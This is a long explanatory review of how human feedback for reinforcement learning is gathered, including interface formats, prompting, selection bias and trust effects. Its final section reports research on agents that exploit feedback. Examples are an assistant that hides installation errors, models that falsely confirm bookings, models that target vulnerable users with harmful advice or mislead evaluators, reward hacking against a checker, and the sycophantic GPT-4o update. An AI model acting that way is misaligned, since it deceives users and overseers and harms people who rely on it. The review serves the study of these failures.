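| Choice between two clips | 2, or 3 with ties | 8.7 answers a minute in the same study | Both clips may be bad |
| Score with references | A number from 0 to 10 | Not compared with other formats | The standard may still change |
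| Slider between two options | 21 in Wilde and colleagues' studies | Slightly harder than a choice, according to users | People place the slider imprecisely |

### Marking, correcting and rewriting

Another way to get more information is to ask people what is wrong. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues) compares four ways of checking a written description of a video. In one example, the description was "Person carries bags of books up the stairs", but the person was carrying paper towels. Depending on their group, participants answered yes or no, marked the wrong words, replaced them, or rewrote the description freely. The analysis covered 136 people, who each had 30 minutes to check up to 100 videos.

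Yes/no answers were the fastest, followed by marking words. Replacing words and free rewriting took longest, with no significant difference between them. Free rewriting produced the highest quality scores overall, although it lost this lead in the last quarter of the session. The scoring contributed to its advantage because a yes/no answer could score only 0 or 1, while a person who rewrote a description could earn more than 1 by adding correct details.

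The researchers also trained two AI models to check descriptions using this feedback. Models trained on free text or corrected words were the most accurate, but yes/no answers also worked well and took people far less effort. The test set contained only ten videos, and the models received the person's feedback along with the description, so they could partly copy the person's verdict. The study therefore gives better evidence about how much effort each format takes than about which would train the best agent.

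### Comparing groups of clips

The formats so far leave the program to decide which behaviour people see. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let people look through the agent's behaviour themselves and compare whole groups of clips at once. Their interface works as follows:

1. The program measures how similar the agent's one-second clips are. It aligns their movements in time, so a slow step and a quick one can still count as alike.
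2. It merges similar clips into small groups, and similar groups into larger ones. A circular chart displays the result, with single clips on the innermost ring and larger groups further out.
3. The person clicks a segment of the chart to select all the clips under it. Grey lines suggest comparisons, and coloured lines mark those the person has already made.
4. Two selected groups play side by side. The person can remove a clip that doesn't belong or move it to the other group, and then chooses the group that is closer to the desired behaviour.
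5. The program turns this choice into pairs of clips and trains the reward model on them.

The program suggests groups using an extension of the disagreement rule from 2017. It favours a pair of groups if its reward models disagree about which is better and the clips within each group seem about equally good. It applies a small penalty if the groups differ in size. The chart never shows the predicted rewards, because they might influence the person's answer.

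Suppose a person selects five clips of the robot setting plates down gently and three of it dropping them, and prefers the first group. The program could pair every clip in the first group with every clip in the second, making 15 pairs, as an earlier system called CLRVis did. When Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour. They therefore draw only as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, here five, and make sure every clip appears at least once. If one of the "gentle" clips actually shows a plate breaking, it can then produce one false pair instead of three.

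### Two results that measure different things

The researchers first tested the method on six simulated tasks, with programs in place of people. After 400 comparisons, agents trained with interactive group comparisons earned an average of 69.34% more reward, on a rescaled measure, than agents trained with standard pairwise comparisons. A version that compared only the groups the program suggested earned 41.3% more than the pairwise version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

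The simulated person selected groups by their true average reward, so that its comparisons covered the whole range from poor to good behaviour. A real person does not know those rewards, sees only an abstract chart until they click on part of it, and has to judge the clips by watching them. The 69.34% is therefore what the interface might achieve with somebody who explores very well.

The group methods also produced more training data. From 400 comparisons, the pairwise method produced 400 pairs, the interactive method about 690, and the version with suggested groups about 1,209. When the researchers gave all three the same number of pairs, the interactive method still scored highest, but its lead over the pairwise method was no longer significant. The version with suggested groups scored lowest. Group comparisons alone seem to help mainly by producing more pairs, while choosing the groups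 well makes each pair more useful.

The second result comes from ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right, spending 21 minutes with the new interface and 21 minutes with a standard pairwise one. Nine of the ten produced more preferences with the new interface, and the group produced 86.7% more overall, or about 381 per person compared with 204.

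The program derived these preference pairs, so counting them doesn't show how many judgements people made. Choosing the five gentle clips over the three careless ones counts as five preferences. Pairs from one judgement also share its mistakes, and a clip may appear in several of them. Still, the extra pairs were no less accurate, as 10.8% contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for the pairwise interface. When a person compares groups of similar clips, misjudging one clip is less likely to change the answer.

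The resulting agents earned an average reward of 1,043 with group comparisons, about 61% more than the 648 with pairwise ones, but ten people were too few to establish the difference statistically. Group comparisons produced the better agent for seven of the ten. Some of the others gave more preferences with group comparisons than with pairwise ones and still got a worse agent.

The experts liked the new interface's overview and extra control, but they rated the pairwise interface easier to use. One expert who gave many preferences with the new interface described it as more mentally demanding. The participants knew the field and had half an hour of training with the tools, so the study doesn't show how ordinary users would cope.

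In separate demonstrations, the researchers used the interface to teach behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned a double backflip from 1,032 derived preferences, collected in 34 minutes, and a two-legged robot learned to do the splits from 616. The researchers recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round, and doubt that the circular chart would suit behaviour that varies in thousands of ways, such as text.

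### Displays for text

Text poses a different problem, because people have to read both options in full before they can compare them. Shi describes DxHF, an interface that uses a language model to extract the separate factual claims from two replies and lists them side by side. Lines labeled with keywords connect similar claims, and claims less relevant to the user's question appear fainter. Pointing at a claim highlights the matching one in the other reply. The person can switch back to the full text at any time before choosing the better reply.

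Suppose two coding agents each change the time limit in a settings file and write a report. Both reports claim that the new limit works, but only one claims that the other settings are intact. A reader might miss this difference in two pages of prose. DxHF would list each report's claims, and the extra claim would have no counterpart in the other list, so the omission would be easier to notice.

The interface doesn't verify the claim, so the person still has to check the file or trust the report. The extracting model can also leave out a claim or change its meaning, and fading a claim suggests that it is unimportant before the person has decided. Kompatscher and colleagues avoided a similar influence by hiding the predicted rewards. DxHF reduces the amount of reading but still influences people somewhat. They can use the button for the original text to check the list when they have doubts.

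Shi expects interfaces to need more of this help as AI systems produce work that is harder to evaluate. Comparing two versions of a program, for example, means reading both and perhaps running them. An interface could show an agent's intermediate steps as well as its final result, and other models could summarise long outputs or point out possible problems. People would then judge the agent partly by another model's account, so mistakes in that account could also affect the reward.

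### Toolkits for several kinds of feedback

Building such an interface takes work that many researchers have avoided. White and colleagues complain that one widely used code base supports only simulated feedback, and that the interface from the 2017 work depends on Google's cloud services and is hard to set up. In 2023, Metz and colleagues, who also created the nine-dimension classification, released RLHF-Blender, a configurable interface for collecting different kinds of human feedback. Yuan and colleagues published Uni-RLHF in 2024. It defines five kinds of feedback, and according to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, they collected labelled data for two of them.

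A toolkit lets researchers mix feedback formats, but they still have to decide which ones are worth collecting. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compared six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. It tested them on ten simulated tasks, including walking robots and motorway driving. For each type, a program generated about 10,000 examples from the true reward or from expert agents. The two kinds of description generally produced the best agents and were also robust to random errors, while ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy as errors increased.

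These results come entirely from simulated trainers, and the descriptions are the least realistic part of the simulation. The program grouped similar situations and actions, took the average of each group, and labelled that average with the group's average true reward. For the table-clearing robot, this would be like asking someone to score a particular combination of gripper height and arm speed. A person would be more likely to say "carry full cups slowly", which a program would have to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

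They also trained agents on the average of all six reward models. On a simulated running robot, the average did as well as the best single type, but on a walking robot it did no better than a typical one, so collecting more kinds of feedback doesn't guarantee a better reward. A closer match between the learned reward and the true one didn't reliably produce a better agent either. On a humanoid robot, some agents performed nearly as well as experts even though their learned rewards correlated poorly with the true one.

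### Faces and brain activity

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* covers signals that people send without intending to teach, such as facial expressions, gaze, and error potentials, which are changes in brain activity when a person notices a mistake. These signals take little or no conscious effort, but unlike a button press, they have no predefined meaning, so a statistical model has to translate them into a reward.

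Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, collected data for such a model at a science museum in Amsterdam. A camera recorded the faces of 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 while they trained a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers told some participants that their expressions would help train the agent, but only key presses did, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in the museum.

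Afterwards, the researchers trained a neural network on recordings of 498 people to predict from a person's face whether they had pressed the key for positive or negative feedback. Predictions were more accurate for participants who believed their expressions counted, since they tended to exaggerate them. Competition between trainers also made faces more expressive and easier to read. In a later simulation, an agent learned from the predicted feedback alone.

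The clearest expressions came from people whose instructions led them to think they were teaching with their faces, so the feedback was partly deliberate and may not have been effortless. The network also learned from moments when people pressed a key, but an agent would benefit most from reading faces when nobody is pressing anything. Expressions may mean something else then. A trainer might laugh when Mario falls into a pit without wanting to see it again.

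A fairly unreliable signal can be useful if it provides enough independent evidence. Under the formula from Advise, a key press that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that an action is good by 9. A reading of a face that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5, so it takes five or six readings to match one key press. A camera can collect that many in a second, but they would not be independent, as the formula assumes, because they would all show the same smile.

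Li and colleagues also describe an earlier system, face valuing, that used facial expressions directly. It learned to predict reward from a user's face and adapted to the user's changing preferences in a task about choosing a grip. It therefore needed fewer deliberate signals, but it was tested on only one well-trained user. With brain signals, the agent also has to find the cause. An error potential may show that a person has noticed a mistake, but if the robot is carrying a cup past a guest while its base rolls over a napkin, the signal doesn't identify which of the two the person noticed.

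## When people are asked and how giving feedback affects them

Suppose the table-clearing robot has a screen with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. The screen can show a rating prompt after every third table, or stay dark until somebody touches it. Even with the same buttons, the two designs will collect ratings at different moments, and often from people in different moods.

### Asking for a rating or waiting for one

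In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested this difference at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sorted objects by colour in a simulated workshop. A humanoid robot brought the crates and carried the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots. A pop-up window asked, "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?", and participants answered with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

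For one group, the window appeared after every third crate the robot took to the belt. The other group could open it at any time by pressing a button on the controller. After a session of up to 15 minutes, participants filled in questionnaires about how safe they felt, how demanding the work was and how much control they had. Of the 48 people who finished, the researchers excluded four who had given no ratings.

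| | Prompted | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Ratings per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive ratings | 93% | 78% |
| Effect of one step up in perceived safety on the odds of a thumbs-up | × 1.07 | × 2.9 |

The prompted group gave more ratings but fewer thumbs-down. The averages imply about 0.6 thumbs-down per person in that group and 1.2 in the other. The groups did not clearly differ in workload or in time spent per rating.

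The last row compares the ratings with the safety questionnaire. Among people who chose when to give ratings, those who had felt safer gave a clearly larger share of positive ones. Among people who were prompted, the ratings had almost no relation to how safe they had felt. This difference between the groups is statistically credible, but with so few participants it could be anything from slight to very large.

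The questionnaire covered the whole session, so this result shows that unprompted ratings distinguish people who felt safe from people who did not. It doesn't show that the ratings identify dangerous moments. To test this, the researchers calculated how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before each rating. They concluded that unprompted ratings were more sensitive to danger, but the evidence was weak, and their estimates for danger to the participant slightly favored the opposite conclusion.

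Coroiu and colleagues suggest two other reasons why prompted people approved so often. The window appeared just after the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in an approving mood. The robot also stopped automatically when it came within a metre of anyone, so its distance was always "sufficient" in the sense that it caused no collisions. The researchers didn't train a robot on the ratings, so it is unknown whether five unprompted ratings would teach a robot more than nine prompted ones.

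Repeated questions can also wear people out. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study in which a learning program asked its teachers a stream of questions. Some of the teachers said this made them "turn their brain off".

### Using approval to give directions

People who can give feedback whenever they like also choose what to use it for. In the Sophie's Kitchen experiment, Thomaz and colleagues told participants that they could only give feedback and could not tell Sophie, a simulated robot, what to do. Participants could click on an object to show what a feedback message was about. Under the instructions, these messages should have been about the object Sophie had just used, but for 8 of the 18 participants, fewer than half were. In interviews, many said they had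 been pointing out what Sophie should use next.

The learning algorithm ignored which object a person had clicked. If someone gave positive feedback on the bowl to mean "pick this up", the algorithm strengthened whatever Sophie had just done, such as turning away from the shelf. Many participants noticed that clicking on objects made no difference and stopped doing it.

About 70% of messages were positive. Most participants gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Some believed that the robot would learn better from praise. The researchers also suspected that criticism seemed useless to participants because the algorithm didn't visibly react to it.

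Thomaz and colleagues responded by giving guidance its own input. In the next version, people used the left mouse button to give feedback and the right button to direct Sophie's attention to an object. The program then tried to choose an action involving that object. In a second user study, they found that learning improved significantly on several measures. They also planned to have Sophie undo its last action after a negative message, where possible, so that people could see their criticism take effect.

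Bignold and colleagues compared evaluation and direction in separate groups. Twenty students with no machine learning experience learned the solution to Mountain Car, the valley-climbing task that Knox and Stone had used for TAMER, and then helped an agent with it. Ten approved or disapproved of the agent's last action, and ten suggested whether it should accelerate left or right next. The second group gave advice on more than twice as many steps, and its advice was right almost twice as often.

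Timing may explain much of the difference in accuracy. The car should normally keep accelerating in the direction it is already moving, so a "left" that arrives one step late is usually still correct. But an equally late approval applies to the next action, which an untrained agent chooses almost at random. In a task where the right action changes at every step, late directions could be as misleading as late approvals.

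The difference in effort is also less certain than it looks, because it was no longer significant by the usual standard (p = 0.11) once the researchers accounted for trainers having more chances to respond in some sessions than in others. They had set their own threshold at 0.1146, exactly the p-value of another comparison they counted as significant.

### Drawing more feedback out of trainers

Sophie's participants sent more messages as the session went on, apparently because they saw that their feedback was helping. In several studies of TAMER, by contrast, people gave plenty of feedback early in training and very little later, as Li and colleagues point out.

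Instructions can affect how much feedback people give. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues first asked people training a Tetris agent to press a key if it had made a good or bad move. In the next experiment, they asked people to press it if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent. People responded less often in that experiment, although the agents were nearly identical. Whether people thought they were teaching the agent or only criticising a recording had no detectable effect on how often they responded.

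The second experiment tested whether an agent could get more feedback by misbehaving. When a trainer's feedback became less frequent, the agent chose moves that it predicted the trainer would like less. Across all participants, misbehaving didn't significantly increase feedback, and these agents learned to play worse than agents that always chose the move they rated highest. Among the trainers whose agents learned to play well, the misbehaving agents seemed to receive more feedback, but this comparison included only 26 people and the difference was not quite significant.

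Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the poorer learning. Trainers may have become frustrated and given worse feedback, or the extra feedback may have been about the wrong moves, since learning to tell a bad move from a terrible one doesn't help an agent choose between the two best.

Displaying information about the agent is another way to seek people's attention. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) had 51 people train Tetris agents online over a week. One group saw a bar chart of the agent's scores in past games, another saw a chart of its uncertainty about each move, and a third saw neither.

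| Display | Amount of feedback | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 927 |
| Past scores | 1.7 times as much | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 3.9 times as much | 645 |

The differences in feedback were significant, but the differences in lines cleared were not. Still, nearly four times as much feedback produced no sign of a better player. The way the program calculated uncertainty suggests why. It looked for the three most similar situations in which the agent had received feedback, and added up their distances with weights of 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15. If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty is

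0.55 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.15 × 6 = 3.2.

Once the trainer presses a key, the current situation itself counts as one with feedback, at a distance of 0. The uncertainty becomes

0.55 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.2.

The bar falls by the same amount whether the trainer praises or criticises the move, and whether or not the judgement is right. Li and colleagues suspect that trainers focused on shrinking the bar and paid too little attention to the game. A score display carries less of this risk, because trainers can raise the score only by making the agent play better.

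### How correcting a system changes opinions of it

Giving feedback can also change what people think of the system. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that people who corrected an image-recognition system trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) followed this up with three controlled experiments. Each used a system that was right 80% of the time and never learned from participants' answers.

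In the first, 107 people checked 90 images in which the system had tried to draw boxes around human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. In each group, some heard that the system would learn from their answers between rounds, and a 45-second pause made this believable.

People who corrected the boxes had a significantly worse impression of how the system had changed over time. They also tended to think it was less accurate, but the researchers report this difference as not significant (p = 0.050). Trust didn't differ significantly either. The paper's abstract still states that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, which fits the 2020 results better than the results of this experiment. The experiment also isn't an independent check on the 2020 results, because two of its four conditions reuse the earlier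 data. Believing that the system was learning made no difference. On average, participants rated the system as less accurate in the last round than in the first.

The other two experiments used short passages from history and computer science textbooks. The system named the subject of each passage and listed the five words that had most influenced its choice. One group believed its answers went only to researchers for quality control. A second group corrected the system's choice of subject, and a third also picked better words. Neither kind of feedback affected trust or perceived accuracy among the 144 online workers in one experiment or the 94 university students in the other. This time, participants in every group thought the system was getting more accurate. The researchers varied the order of the passages for the students, which rules out passage order as the explanation.

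Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference depends on how subjective the feedback is. A box around a face is either right or wrong, so correcting one draws attention to an obvious failure. Choosing the most telling words is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like teaching the system how one thinks. This is plausible, but none of the experiments varied subjectivity alone. The image and text tasks also differed in material, length and type of mistake.

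The experiments do show that people's opinion of a system can drift when the system hasn't changed, downwards in one task and upwards in another. If the same happens to people who train agents, their ratings may shift during a session for this reason too. However, the researchers measured overall impressions and did not test whether the drift affected later feedback.

Being able to give feedback can also make people more accepting of a system. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more willing to use an imperfect system if they could adjust its output. But when people see no effect from their feedback, they can become more frustrated than if they had been unable to give any.

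### Missing feedback is not random

When people choose when to respond, their silence is also related to what they think. Suppose the robot clears 100 tables and does a bad job on 20. People report half of the bad jobs and a tenth of the good ones, so the developer receives 10 negative reports and 8 positive ones. The estimated failure rate is

10 ÷ 18 = 56%,

although the true rate is 20%. Collecting more reports of this kind doesn't help. After a million tables, the estimate would still be about 56%. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*, because whether a rating exists depends on what the rating would have been.

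This can distort training as well as measurement. If a positive report counts as 1, a negative one as −1 and silence as 0, the robot's average reward is (8 − 10) ÷ 100 = −0.02 per table. A robot that stays in the corner and gets no reports would average 0, so training would favour doing nothing over a job that the robot does well four times out of five.

If people always report at these rates, developers can still tell which behaviours fail less often. A method that fails 10% of the time would appear to fail 36% of the time, compared with 56% for one that fails 20% of the time. But reporting habits vary with the situation. If people keep to these rates at dinner but, in a hurry at breakfast, report only a tenth of all jobs, good or bad, then a true failure rate of 20% appears as 20% at breakfast and 56% at dinner. The developer then spends months improving how the agent handles dinner, although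 it fails just as often at breakfast.

The reports alone cannot show this, because they give two counts and there are three unknowns, the failure rate and the rates at which people report bad and good jobs. The same 10 negative and 8 positive reports could come from a robot that fails at 80 of 100 tables, if people report an eighth of the bad jobs and two-fifths of the good ones.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) examine this problem for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of language models. They took answers that GPT-4 had scored, treated the scores as the truth, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied. About 62% of the answers were good, but the estimate from the simulated ratings was 26%. Grouping the ratings by topic and weighting each topic by how often it actually came up raised the estimate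 only to between 36% and 38%.

Adding rough assumptions about how often users respond brought the estimate much closer, raising it to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The assumptions were that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often. This test favours the method, because the assumptions were close to the rates in the simulation. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the correction gave an error of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

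Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can get the necessary rates from its own feedback records. The table example shows why this is doubtful. The records contain 10 negative reports for every 8 positive ones, a ratio of 1.25, but people are five times as likely to report a bad job as a good one. A developer who knew this would divide the 10 negative reports by 5 and get 2 bad jobs for every 8 good ones, which is the true rate of 20%. Dividing by 2.5 instead would give 4 bad jobs for every 8 good ones, or 33%.

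The direction of the bias may also depend on people's role. Users who just want a job done may speak up mainly when it goes wrong, as the simulation assumed. But Sophie's trainers mostly sent praise while the robot was still making mistakes, and about two-thirds of the evaluations that Bignold and colleagues collected were positive. A correction designed for users who mainly report problems would further inflate estimates based on such trainers' feedback.

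The missing information has to come from outside the voluntary reports, for example from questions about a random sample of tables. If everybody answered honestly, 100 such questions would usually give an estimate within 8 percentage points of the true failure rate. But the DLR's prompted participants gave a thumbs-up 93% of the time, almost regardless of how safe they had felt, so people can answer a prompt without revealing their opinion. A developer could reduce this problem by asking at random moments instead of at the end of a job. The developer could then use the answers to help estimate how often the robot fails, and the unprompted complaints to help find out where.

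## How agents come to exploit the feedback they are trained on

An agent can learn the wrong thing even if everybody answers every question honestly, because training makes behaviour more likely when people approve of it, whether or not it is good. Suppose the table-clearing robot can either carry the crumbs away or push them under a placemat, which is quicker. Both tables look clean, so both methods earn the same approval, and discounting makes the quicker one worth more. The robot can learn to hide crumbs without intending to deceive anyone, because it only has to push them under a placemat once by accident and earn approval for it.

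How far this goes depends partly on how common the exploit is at the start. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), researchers trained a neural network against an automatic checker that accepted some wrong answers. If the checker accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of those are exploits, the share of correct answers is

p × (1 − q).

If the share of answers accepted rises from 40% to 90% while the share of accepted answers that are exploits rises from 50% to 80%, correct accepted answers fall from 20% to 18% of all answers. When exploits initially made up half of the accepted answers, correctness fell throughout training while acceptance rose. When they made up 30%, correctness rose at first and fell later. At 10%, both rose for as long as the researchers kept records. The researchers also showed that the same acceptance record could fit three different accounts of which answers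 were correct, so a rising approval rate doesn't by itself show that an agent is improving.

Some exploits work only on the reward model, such as the endless rallies a Pong agent played in a 2017 experiment, and fresh human comparisons during training can correct them. Cursor's coding agent likewise exploited the way the company turned users' reactions into rewards, by making broken tool calls and asking needless questions.

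Fresh comparisons don't help if the person also approves of the new behaviour. They may approve because they can't see what happened, can't judge it, or like something that is bad for them.

### When the person cannot see what happened

In 2017 OpenAI used people's choices between video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from where the camera stood. People kept comparing new clips during training, but these came from the same camera and showed the same illusion. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A better view can fix this kind of problem once someone has noticed the trick and knows what the old view hid.

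An agent that works on a computer can do much more without people seeing it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs two software packages while a person reads a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the second package, the person can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation.

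Lang and colleagues assume that the person averages over what may have happened. If the person sees o and gives each possible course of events s a probability B(s | o), the run appears to be worth

Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

where G(s) is the true total reward. Suppose skipping the package is worth 0, a failure with an error message −3, and a hidden failure −5, because the user will have to track down the fault later. A person who thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure values the silent log at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. This is better than −3, so comparisons teach the assistant to hide its errors. The silent log looks worse than the honest failure only if the person thinks hiding is more than 60% likely. In simulations, the assistant stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

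Suspicion can cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation doesn't appear in the log unless the assistant adds a long report, which the person would rather not read. If the person tends to assume that an installation missing from the log was skipped, the assistant learns to add the report anyway. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and they call hiding errors *deceptive inflation*.

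They proved that at least one of the two must occur if the policy that looks best to the person is not the best one. A policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus the person's average overestimate, minus their average underestimate. Suppose the best policy is worth 10 but looks worth 8, while the learned policy is worth 7 but looks worth 9. The best policy looks 2 worse than it is and the learned policy looks 2 better, so the person must be overestimating the learned policy more, underestimating it less, or both. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the person always sees the same thing when the same events occur.

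A program can correct for this if it has an accurate model of what the person could see and what they would conclude from it. In four tests with a simulated person, the correction led to the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the answers didn't contain enough information to determine the right reward. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so comparisons can't show how much the person minds the suppression. The correction also depends on modeling people's beliefs, which are hard to specify and vary from person to person.

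*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure in language models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to respond badly when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

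A rating given on the day of travel would have exposed the false confirmations. Delayed ratings suit failures like this, which users eventually discover, but developers have to wait for them and may receive fewer. *RLHS* (2025) proposes judging simulated consequences instead, which avoids the wait but misses any consequence the simulation fails to predict.

Delaying feedback can also give the agent time to influence the person. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Users who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings, and the model learned to leave out the risks. The researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, but a later judgement helps only if the harm is apparent by then.

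### When the person cannot judge the work

Sometimes a person can see all of an agent's work and still can't tell whether it is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes this problem worse. They had people check work that language models produced before and after this training, on tasks where the researchers knew the correct answers.

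In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which version of the model they were checking.

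The researchers trained one reading model on a reward learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and another on a reward learned from people's choices between chatbot replies. They didn't have enough human judgements for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, which resembled the checks people made in a pilot study.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
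|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: choices between chatbot replies | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites the study as evidence that training can push a model into a persuasive style, and reports that correctness fell by 1.8 in the second case.

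The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on its programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds compared with 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Time pressure may have mattered more. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people can't read carefully in three minutes, so evaluators probably relied heavily on the model's argument.

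In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, and may explain much of the result. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll was one of the two lead researchers on the study with simulated users. The original experiment still shows that people can be fooled in this way, since the evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it is no longer good evidence that ordinary training produces models that fool people.

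It is easier to control for the human evaluator's limits when some tasks have known answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on an AI evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Its reasoning became formulaic and less and less related to the task. The collapse didn't happen when the researchers gave the evaluator the correct answers for 10% of the prompts, or even for 1%.

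Surprisingly, 1% was enough, even though a trick that works whenever the evaluator lacks the answer would still earn a reward on the other 99% of prompts. The incentive to use such a trick therefore remains, and longer training might lead to a collapse. Mixing rewards in this way also requires checkable tasks that resemble the ones people can't check.

### When people approve of what is bad for them

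In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users described a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, in therapy-like conversations. Most gave positive feedback for sound advice, but some gave it when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

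Suppose 98 out of 100 users approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals, and one that gives everyone encouragement earns 2. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give each the response it approves of and earn all 100, so training rewards it for working out who is easily influenced. In the main experiment, the descriptions of the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to target them even when the researchers left out this clue.

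Standard tests didn't detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model's scores for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, were about the same as before training. The researchers also tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the data. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations wasn't reliable either. The judge caught much of the bad advice in the training data, but the model could still learn to give harmful advice consistently from the borderline conversations that remained.

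The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and decided how the vulnerable users would respond. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to find and exploit a small group of users, but it does not show how many real users would reward harmful advice.

Milder sycophancy is easier to measure. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", which gave them no new information. The researchers think that training on human approval taught the models to treat a challenge as a sign of error, but they did not test this explanation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in preference data can grow into a change in behaviour.

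### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

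OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably increased the sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report results with only the ratings removed, so it is unclear how much of the problem the ratings caused.

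The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive user response. The user trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because it relied on measures such as ratings and side-by-side preferences, which also tend to favour agreeable answers.

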